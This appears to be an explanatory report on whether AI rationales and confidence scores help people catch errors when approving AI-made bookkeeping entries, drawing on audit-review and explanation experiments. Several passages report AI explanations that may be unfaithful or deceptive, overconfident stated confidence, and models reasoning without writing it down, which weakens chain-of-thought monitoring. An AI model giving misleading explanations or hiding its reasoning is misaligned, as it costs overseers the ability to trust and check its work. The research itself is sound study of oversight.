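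| Part of the rationale | Where to check it | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Halden charged $12,000 | Invoice and bank statement | True |
| The invoice covers replacement parts | Item description on the invoice, or the delivery note | False: it lists a complete new machine |
| The last three payments went to Repairs and Maintenance | General ledger and the earlier invoices | True, but those invoices were for servicing |
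| Upkeep of existing equipment is an expense | The company's accounting policy | True, but it doesn't apply to a new machine |
| These considerations led to the choice | No accounting document | Unknown: the software may have copied the earlier entries |

Only one claim about the purchase is false, but the entry depends on it. A reviewer who opens the invoice can find the false claim in under a minute, while one who reads only the rationale sees a consistent argument. Checking the invoice also works whether or not the rationale is faithful to the model's reasoning, because it tests the entry and not the model. If the invoice lists only "supply and fit unit, packing line", the reviewer has to ask whoever ordered the work.

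### When reading a rationale carries information

Suppose again that a business has 2,000 entries a month, of which 3% are wrong. A reviewer reads every rationale and flags the entries whose rationales seem unconvincing, which are 40% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones. These rates are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Wrong entries | Right entries | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
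| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 | 19.8% |
| Approved | 36 | 1,843 | 1,879 | 1.9% |
| All | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 3.0% |

About 20% of the flagged entries are wrong, compared with 3% of all entries. The flagged entries are therefore well worth investigating, even though most of them are right. Among the approved entries, 1.9% are still wrong.

In general, with p and d again standing for the error rate and the catch rate, and f for the share of right entries that the reviewer flags,

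share of flagged entries that are wrong = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f].

Flagging entries with unconvincing rationales helps find errors only if the reviewer finds rationales for wrong entries unconvincing more often than those for right entries. Suppose 60 of 2,000 entries are wrong, and the reviewer finds 40% of the rationales unconvincing in both groups. The reviewer then flags 800 entries, of which 24 are wrong. That is 3%, the same as among the approved entries, so investigating 800 entries picked at random would uncover just as many errors on average.

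An overall catch rate of 40% can also hide errors that the rationales give no sign of. Suppose half of the 60 errors are missing-fact errors whose rationales sound just as good as those for right entries, and the reviewer flags 5% of them (one or two). To reach 40% overall, the reviewer must flag 75% of the other errors. About four-fifths of the errors left after approval are then missing-fact errors, and reading the same rationales more carefully won't find them.

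### What a confidence score adds

Researchers call a confidence score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) describes the usual check, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If the software is right 97% of the time and gives every entry a score of 97%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which entries to check. Like rationales, scores help reviewers find errors only if they differ often enough between wrong entries and right ones, with wrong entries scoring lower.

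A score can also be right on average but much too high for new suppliers. Suppose the software gives 1,000 entries a score of 95%, and 950 are correct. Of the 900 entries from familiar suppliers, 882 (98%) are correct, but of the 100 from new suppliers, only 68 are. The overall accuracy matches the score, even though nearly a third of the new suppliers' entries are wrong. If the business automatically posts everything scored at 95% or above, those 32 errors enter the books without review.

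The mix of transactions differs between businesses too. In *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation*, Aluffi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on bank transactions from UK manufacturers. On data kept out of training, it was right 73.5% of the time, and only 90.4% of the time even when its confidence was high. They adjusted its scores to match how often each category occurs in real accounts. They warn that without this adjustment, the model could classify a power-engineering firm's payments to contractors as utilities, because the descriptions resemble energy bills. An adjustment based on one company's mix of payments may not suit another's.

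It also matters whether software calculates the confidence score from the probabilities inside the model or asks the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because training teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often such people are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random but reports its true odds of being correct.

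A reviewer who sees a low score beside a weak rationale may treat them as two separate warnings. Suppose 3% of entries are wrong, and each warning appears for 40% of wrong entries and 5% of right ones. If the warnings were independent within each group, an entry with both would be wrong about 66% of the time. But both may come from the same model and the same misreading of an invoice. If they always appear together, the second adds no information, and an entry with both would be wrong only about 20% of the time. Similarly, a high score and a fluent rationale may both come from the same mistake, so seeing both may be no more reassuring than seeing one.

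### The case for showing rationales

A rationale still gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. Without one, the reviewer of the machine entry sees only an account and an amount. A reviewer who reads that the invoice covers replacement parts knows which document to open and what to look for.

There is also evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases such as predicting whether an employee would soon quit. Other AI models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar one. When they also saw the explanation, they made between 11% and 37% fewer wrong predictions, depending on the model. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that it contained some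 information about how the model decides. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also improved people's predictions.

A reviewer who can predict what software will do may still not know whether it is right. The reviewer may correctly expect every Halden invoice to go to repairs without knowing that a particular invoice is for a machine. The prediction is still useful for deciding which suppliers to watch.

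Saved rationales help most after someone discovers a mistake. Once the company learns about the machine, it can search for other rationales that mention replacement parts and check those invoices. The search will miss errors with the same cause but a different stated reason, so the company also needs to search by supplier and account. It also needs to keep the documents and past entries that the software used.

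The model's longer reasoning may also be worth saving, where the product makes it available, because it can contain doubts that the short rationale leaves out. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden changes of mind appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had shifted substantially, so a reversal in the reasoning is a good reason to recheck an entry. But the reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some design changes let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

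## Which errors reviewers find and which they miss

A reviewer can catch the error from the invoice for the $12,000 machine only if they open it and know that a machine is an asset. Few experiments have tested how often people do this when approving bookkeeping entries. Auditing researchers have studied a similar problem for decades by planting errors in one auditor's documented work and counting how many another auditor finds.

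### Auditors checking auditors

Approving an AI's rationale is similar to reviewing audit work, but with much less evidence. External auditors test whether a company's accounts are right. Junior staff do much of the routine testing and record it in workpapers, which contain schedules of figures, references to invoices and bank statements, and memos explaining the conclusions. A more senior auditor then reviews the workpapers. According to the American audit regulator, quoted in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016), the reviewer checks that the preparer did and documented the work, that the procedures achieved their purpose, and that the results support the conclusions.

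*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) reports that reviewers in earlier experiments rarely found more than 50% of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings, and found fewer than half in somewhat more realistic ones. At a catch rate of 50%, reviewers would miss 30 of the 60 errors in the earlier example of 2,000 monthly entries.

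Gold and colleagues also cite a catch rate of 75%, which would leave 15 errors uncaught. That rate comes from *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) and applies to auditors reviewing errors common in the industry they specialised in. Auditors in the same experiment were not effective at detecting errors when they worked outside their specialism. A bookkeeper with twenty restaurant clients might therefore do well on a restaurant's books and badly on a law firm's.

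Carrasco's reviewers, 76 master's students in accounting with an average of about seven weeks' audit experience, were at the other extreme. Each reviewed workpapers that covered a fictional company's investments and contained eight planted errors. The 67 students in the main analysis found an average of one error each. The scoring was generous, since a comment counted as a find even if it only asked for more work or for guidance on the right point. Not all the errors were subtle. One was a proposed adjustment with its debit and credit reversed, and another was a missing signature. Two others were investments in the wrong category, much like an entry in the wrong account.

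These rates do not apply directly to an approval screen. Eight errors in one set of papers is far more than a bookkeeper would normally see, and audit reviewers have more documents to work from. Some of the planted errors, such as a missing reference, were faults in the audit testing and might not affect the company's accounts. But most of these reviewers were professionals doing familiar work, so there is little reason to expect a busy business owner to do better.

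### What juniors and managers find

In this research, a mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a wrongly copied number. A conceptual error is a misapplied audit procedure or a misreading of its results, so the term covers more than misapplied accounting rules. Gold and colleagues report that in Robert Ramsay's 1994 experiment, audit seniors were better than managers, who rank above them, at detecting mechanical errors, while managers were better at detecting conceptual ones.

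Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down. Staff auditors were more accurate than seniors at identifying mechanical errors and less accurate at identifying conceptual ones. They conclude that people's "review template", roughly their mental list of what to look for, becomes more conceptual as they are promoted. Junior auditors spend their days agreeing totals and copying figures, so they know where that work goes wrong, while managers spend more of their time deciding whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

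Reviewers probably miss some errors through inattention and others through lack of knowledge. A manager who knows how to add up a column may still miss a wrong total by not checking it. A junior who has never learned that a machine is an asset can study a wrong entry for an hour and still approve it. Asking reviewers to be more careful could help the manager but not the junior.

Inexperienced reviewers can miss most mechanical errors. Carrasco's students found about 10% of the five errors classed as mechanical and 17% of the three classed as conceptual. To test whether practice would help, Carrasco had half the students first prepare a similar set of workpapers, while the others reviewed a finished set. Some students in each half worked in a room with a person playing an audit manager, who they knew would not check their work. Students who had both the practice and the manager found 1.14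 of the five mechanical errors on average, compared with 0.26 to 0.38 in the other three groups. Practice without the manager did not help, and neither practice nor the manager's presence clearly affected how many conceptual errors students found. The best group had only 14 students, so this is weak evidence that preparing entries makes people better at reviewing them.

AI systems that prepare workpapers also make errors that require an experienced reviewer to catch. Auditors who examined such workpapers for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) repeatedly found amounts supported by the client's own report instead of outside evidence such as a bank statement.

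Reviewers of different ranks find different errors, so combining their reviews helps. Harding and Trotman pooled the results of auditors in pairs and found that a staff auditor and a senior outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. Suppose a senior catches 50% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, and a manager catches 30% and 50%. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of each kind and catches 65%. Two such seniors would catch 75% of mechanical errors but only 51% of conceptual ones. In practice, the two seniors would probably do worse, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

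Real teams do not always find as many errors as pooled individual results suggest. Owhoso and colleagues compared teams of seniors and managers with the combined results of seniors and managers who had worked alone. Within their industry specialism, the real teams found fewer mechanical errors, possibly because each member left the arithmetic to the other, but they found as many conceptual ones. Outside their specialism, the real teams found fewer errors of both kinds.

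### The case against dividing the work

If juniors and managers are good at finding different kinds of error, it seems sensible for each to look only for their own kind, as auditing guidance used to recommend. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) tested this with 35 managers and 39 seniors, the rank below manager, who reviewed a realistic set of workpapers. Half of them specialised, with seniors concentrating on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones, and the rest looked for all errors.

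The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. *Workpaper Reviews*, a summary of Bamber and Ramsay's (2001) follow-up paper on efficiency, reports that they were also slower on average. The combined reviews of seniors and managers were still more effective than those of either rank alone, so these results are evidence against dividing up the errors between reviewers but not against having two reviewers.

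Habit may explain part of it. Surveys suggested that auditors commonly did all-round reviews, so the specialised reviewers may have been doing an unfamiliar job. Looking for only one kind of error also has a practical drawback, because checking for one kind often reveals the other. A reviewer who opens the machine's invoice to compare the amount also sees that it describes a new machine, but a reviewer told to check only figures would confirm that the $12,000 matches and stop there.

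Accounting software can unintentionally narrow a review. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, puts its tips on the fields it has marked for review, which may draw attention away from an error in an unmarked field. Bamber and Ramsay did not test anything like this, but their result is a reason to test whether highlighting helps before assuming it does.

### More work and more confidence

Reviewers who check more do not necessarily find more errors. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) compared auditors reviewing the work of people they knew with auditors reviewing strangers' work. The second group redid more of the testing but did not find more errors in the results for individual items.

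When the task was complex, reviewers who knew the preparer found more errors in the overall conclusion than reviewers who did not, but there was no difference on a routine task. Knowing a colleague's habits may help a reviewer decide which conclusions to question. People who use the same accounting software every day may also learn how it usually behaves, but if the vendor replaces the underlying model, what they learned may no longer apply.

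Reviewers also overestimate their own accuracy. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgements about errors in workpapers. For example, an overconfident reviewer might be 80% sure of each judgement but right only 60% of the time. Overconfidence did not differ between the two ranks or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

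Audit partners have trouble predicting which errors their subordinates will find, so they cannot easily correct for the ones that are missed. *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?* (Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski, 2008) asked partners to predict whether managers or seniors would detect particular errors, then compared the predictions with what the managers and seniors had detected. The partners were more accurate about mechanical errors than conceptual ones. They were no more accurate about frequent and important errors than about rare and minor ones. A firm that relies on a partner's opinion of its reviewers may therefore be most mistaken about conceptual errors, which are also the hardest for its junior staff to catch.

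*Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence* reports that telling auditors how a colleague had performed could reduce their overconfidence in that colleague, depending on their working relationship. Such feedback is scarce in bookkeeping. If a reviewer approves a wrong account and nobody notices, the reviewer has no reason to think the approval was a mistake.

Finding an error also does no good unless the person reports it. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which they discovered a workpaper error after the formal review had finished, and the error suggested a significant misstatement in the client's accounts. Auditors were more willing to report it if their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than if it blamed people for them. In the office that blamed people, they were also more willing to report their own error than a colleague's. Both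 effects appeared only for mechanical errors, not conceptual ones.

Reviewers may feel freer to report an AI's errors than a colleague's, because an AI has no career to damage. But reporting an AI's error late can still expose the person who approved the entry, and Gold and colleagues' results suggest that an office where people are blamed for mistakes could discourage such reports.

### When the preparer writes to persuade

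A workpaper memo, in which a preparer explains a conclusion to a reviewer, is the nearest human equivalent of an AI's rationale. Rich, Solomon and Trotman proposed in 1997 that audit review be viewed partly as persuasion, because the preparer wants the work approved and the reviewer knows it. Preparers can tailor the papers to appeal to the reviewer, which researchers call "stylisation". For example, they may give more space to evidence that supports their conclusion or take the most care over what the reviewer usually checks.

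*A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors stylised their own workpapers, but they were less aware of their subordinates doing the same.

Reviewers can recognise an obviously slanted memo. In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001), auditors reviewed a memo on whether a client's major customer would pay what it owed. Some memos concluded that the customer would pay and others that it would not. Each was either neutrally structured or arranged to emphasise the evidence for its conclusion and play down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was slanted.

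This is encouraging, but it also means that reviewers gave more weight to the neutral memos. AI rationales usually have an even tone, as does the one for the machine in the previous section. Reviewers who are good at detecting a slanted argument may be unable to detect a false premise in a calm one.

Reviewers' own habits can also hinder the review. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, varied whether preparers focused more on avoiding errors in their conclusions or in their documentation. How well reviewers coped depended on their rank and their sensitivity to stylisation. Their usual mental checklist sometimes helped them respond and sometimes interfered. For instance, a manager who always concentrates on the conclusion could overlook poor documentation in a workpaper whose conclusion is carefully presented.

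Asking for a more complete memo is not a reliable remedy. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003), auditors reviewed a case based on a real company that had suffered fraud. They assessed its control environment, the general conditions that help a company prevent fraud and error, and justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo. A supporting memo argues for the conclusion, a balanced memo covers both sides, and a component memo lists the important positive and negative evidence for each part of the task.

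Auditors who wrote an unrestricted component memo thought the company better protected against fraud than the other groups did, even though this type of memo looks the most thorough. Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to working through the evidence part by part, which drew attention to more of the good signs. Most of the evidence was positive, as it can be even in a company where fraud is taking place. The type of memo could also affect the judgements of the auditors who reviewed it.

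A bookkeeping rationale could have the same weakness if it listed every point in favour of an account. Most of the points in the machine's rationale were true, so a reviewer who counted them would approve the entry.

Human memos differ from AI rationales in ways that could matter. A memo is normally longer than a note on an approval screen, and its preparer is a colleague who can explain the work in person and will have to answer for mistakes. These experiments also compared one kind of memo with another, so they cannot show whether reviewers catch more errors with a rationale than without one.

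### Checking figures attributed to an AI

The experiment that comes closest to an approval screen used company emissions reports instead of ledgers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the value correct or incorrect. (Scopes are categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.)

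The researchers chose the values themselves, without using an AI, and copied the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task in earlier work. This let them control where the errors appeared, and they had experts' answers for comparison. The first three tables were part of the experiment's design, so only the last seven, four of which had wrong values, counted towards the results.

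The results depended heavily on what was wrong:

| What the participant saw | Share who judged it correctly | A similar case in bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| A value with a wrong digit or similar slip | 82% | $1,480 recorded as $1,840 |
| A real value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | The previous month's figure taken from a statement |
| A value that broke the definitions | 31% | A new machine recorded as repairs |
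| A correct value that took specialist knowledge to recognise | 21% | A refundable deposit correctly recorded as an asset |

Participants who missed the definition error had been taught the definitions in a tutorial and could reread them at the bottom of every screen. Under these rules, for example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Participants evidently found it much harder to apply a rule to an unfamiliar table than to look it up, so a rationale that quotes the right accounting rule may help less than its author expects.

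The bottom row of the table shows false alarms on a correct value from BlackBerry's report. Recognising that the value was correct required knowing two different ways to measure Scope 2 emissions. About 79% of participants marked it wrong, whereas only 31% marked the definition error wrong. In these two kinds of difficult case, a manager who investigated only the flags would have spent most of the effort on correct values.

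The four kinds of error are spread over four wrong values, so each catch rate must rest on very few tables. With thousands of participants, the rate for a particular table is precise, but another definition error could be much easier or harder to spot. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the gap between 31% and the other two rates, which is large enough to take seriously, especially as it fits the auditing experiments.

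### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also varied what participants had to do when they rejected a value. Half had to type a correction, and the others only had to mark the value incorrect. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors.

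Most accounting software also makes correcting an entry more work than approving it. Accepting a suggested account takes one click, whereas changing it means searching a list of perhaps 66 accounts and choosing the right one. A reviewer with a vague suspicion may approve the entry to avoid the search. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them, so that finding an error does not create more work for the person who finds it.

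Offering a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. All participants were paid £1.95 for the task, and half could earn another £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may have already been trying and not known enough to do better. If they lacked the knowledge, a larger payment would not have helped with the definition error.

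The study used the first three tables to test the effect of first impressions. The AI's values in these tables were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the next seven tables. Either they considered each value afresh or their opinion of AI was already settled.

Some evidence supports the idea that opinions were settled. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of their advantage. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the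 AI enthusiasts.

The sceptics' higher accuracy may not carry over to bookkeeping, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. If suspicion raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by five percentage points, accuracy on those seven values would improve. Among 2,000 entries with 60 errors, the same change would catch three more errors and add 97 false alarms.

Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, longer than the 34 seconds people in the Digits study took to categorise a transaction from scratch. The participants spent no longer on wrong values than on right ones. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Someone who approves a screenful of entries in a minute gives each one far less attention than these participants did.

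The experiment had no group that extracted the values without a suggestion, so it cannot show whether the supposed AI's answer made people less accurate. The answer also came without reasons, so participants had only the value and the table to go on. The participants were not accountants, and a qualified accountant would probably do better than 31% on conceptual errors in a ledger, but many small-business owners who approve their own entries are not accountants either.

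### How the mix of errors changes the catch rate

In the audit papers and emissions tables, a reviewer with enough knowledge could have found the planted errors from the material provided. That material would not be enough to find a missing-fact error, such as the owner's anniversary dinner filed under Meals. The owner would spot the dinner immediately, but might approve recording the machine as repairs.

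Suppose an outside bookkeeper catches 80% of mechanical errors, 30% of conceptual errors and no missing-fact errors. The first two rates are close to those in the emissions experiment, but the numbers of errors below are invented. The business then switches to a better model, which makes far fewer mechanical errors but just as many of the other two kinds.

| Kind of error | Old model: errors | Old model: caught | New model: errors | New model: caught |
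|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 30 | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| Conceptual | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Missing-fact | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 35 | 10 |

The books improve slightly, from 30 remaining errors to 25. But the catch rate falls from 50% to 29%, even though the bookkeeper is as good as before. A business that relied on the catch rate it measured with the old model would expect about 17 or 18 errors to remain. Of the 25 that do, 24 are conceptual or missing-fact errors. To reduce them, the business needs a reviewer who knows more about accounting rules or about what the company bought, and those may be two different people.

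## Whether explanations help reviewers reject wrong entries

Participants in the emissions experiment saw an AI's value without any reasons, whereas most accounting programs give a reason with the entry. To measure the effect of the reason, researchers show some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. They then compare how often each group accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. An explanation that makes people accept more of both would lower the catch rate in bookkeeping. None of the experiments below used a ledger, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

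### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people through Prolific. Participants used a short table of facts to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person in a census earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

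People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as they did for right ones. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance the most, possibly because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The even tone of most accounting rationales therefore does not protect reviewers from accepting wrong entries.

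Unlike most bookkeepers, participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The overall gain was (0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9), or about 3.3 points. A hospital that measured only total accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, even though students were missing more of the AI's mistakes.

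The balance would be different in bookkeeping, where far fewer of the AI's answers are wrong. In the earlier example of 2,000 entries, a 4.9-point fall in the catch rate would let about three more of the 60 errors through, but explanations could prevent some of the 39 false alarms. Preventing false alarms would save time, but it would make the books more accurate only if the reviewer would otherwise have changed those entries.

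When the AI was wrong, explanations did the most harm to competent students with an appropriate level of doubt, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Overconfident novices gained the most from explanations overall. If the same is true of bookkeepers, a fluent rationale could do the most harm to reviewers who would otherwise have checked the entry again.

False explanations can be especially convincing. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A false explanation can also do harm when the entry is correct. For example, the software might correctly record a $300 drill as an expense, since the drill costs less than the company's minimum for assets, but give the rationale "tools are always an expense". A reviewer who learns that rule may later approve a $9,000 lathe as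 an expense.

### Screening proposals for a health challenge

A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested written rationales on people doing a real screening job. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the group as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

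There is no answer key for whether a proposal deserves to advance, so in the newest version of the study, a decision counts as wrong if it disagrees with the judgement of four independent experts. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of that version, evaluators without AI made the same choice as GPT-4 54% of the time. Agreement was about 75% both for evaluators who saw only GPT-4's recommendation and for those who also saw a rationale, so the recommendation had a large influence even without a rationale. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts' judgement, but adding a rationale removed that improvement.

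The rationales mattered most when GPT-4 advised rejecting a proposal. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators who saw rationales followed this advice more often and rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Okoone reports that these evaluators also advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. The rationales thus made evaluators more likely to follow advice to reject, whether the advice was good or bad.

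Reviewers can easily justify rejecting a doubtful proposal, but posting the entry is the easy choice on an approval screen. A rationale may influence reviewers most when it supports what they were already inclined to do.

In the earlier version of the study, rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

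When the AI advised failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on that advice were more likely to override it, especially if they also had a rationale. They may have checked a factual claim and found it wrong. However, the researchers did not randomize clicking, so evaluators who already doubted the advice may have clicked more.

### What reviewers stop checking

Explanations can take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered AI suggestions for nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted. People looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge the suggestion. Someone reviewing a bookkeeping entry might similarly look more at the rationale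 and less at the invoice.

A car-pricing experiment suggests that trust and responsibility are two other causes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw an explanation of how much each feature influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI made clear mistakes, then counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one.

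Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly led people to switch to wrong advice less often. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more switches to wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI was right. The experiment assigned explanations at random but measured beliefs about competence and responsibility only by questionnaire, so the evidence for their role is weaker. The explanations were charts of features, which people may treat differently from written reasons.

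Written explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

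AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers to make 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the forecasts came from abnormal inputs, explanations made the models less likely to flag them as unreliable. The models also reported more confidence when they received extra text, whatever it contained. On the first task, though, the explanation raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be due to chance. These results matter more to a business that wants a second model to read the rationales than to one that relies on a person.

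### When explanations have helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5% right. The group with explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers.

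The table compares explanations with the AI's stated probability of being right, on the LSAT questions and in a separate puzzle experiment with 100 people. The LSAT figures for cases where the AI was right are calculated from each group's overall accuracy.

| Task | Help alongside the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probability | 76% | 37.5% |
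| Visual puzzles | Explanation | 84% | 16% |
| LSAT questions | Probability | 55% | 35% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation | 89% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, people with explanations agreed more with right answers but recovered from fewer wrong ones. On the LSAT questions, they did better with both right and wrong answers. The puzzle groups had only about 20 people each, and the difference in recovery narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation, so the type of task may not be the only reason the results differed.

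Still, the type of task may be the reason. If an explanation points to a confusion of correlation with causation in an LSAT argument, the reader can check the passage for it. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and the reader has to picture the shapes before checking it, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

SmarterArticles also summarises five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. People's over-reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Earlier experiments may have found explanations useless because they did not make checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives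 the example of a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task unaided. People accepted the AI's answer instead of checking it.

Explanations do not always make people more compliant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors, but those overrides were no more accurate. A bookkeeping rationale that mentions something suspicious could likewise lead reviewers to flag more entries without choosing better which ones to flag.

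### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument can be written as a simple calculation. Checking an entry is worthwhile when

b × q × L > c.

Here b is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the entry is wrong, and q is the chance that the check would reveal an error if there is one. L is the cost of leaving the error in the books, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a bookkeeper's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. The bookkeeper thinks an entry has a 3% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $50 to fix later, and a check would reveal it 80% of the time. The expected benefit of checking is 0.03 × 0.8 × $50 = $1.20. Finding the invoice and working out the right account takes two minutes and costs $2, so the check isn't worthwhile. If the rationale links to the relevant line of the invoice and cuts the check to 30 seconds, the check costs $0.50 and becomes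 worthwhile.

But the same rationale may reassure the bookkeeper. If it lowers their estimate of the chance of an error from 3% to 1%, the expected benefit of the 30-second check falls to $0.40, and the check no longer seems worthwhile, even though the entry is as likely to be wrong as before. Few reviewers do this calculation, but it shows how an explanation can make checking easier and still lead reviewers to check less.

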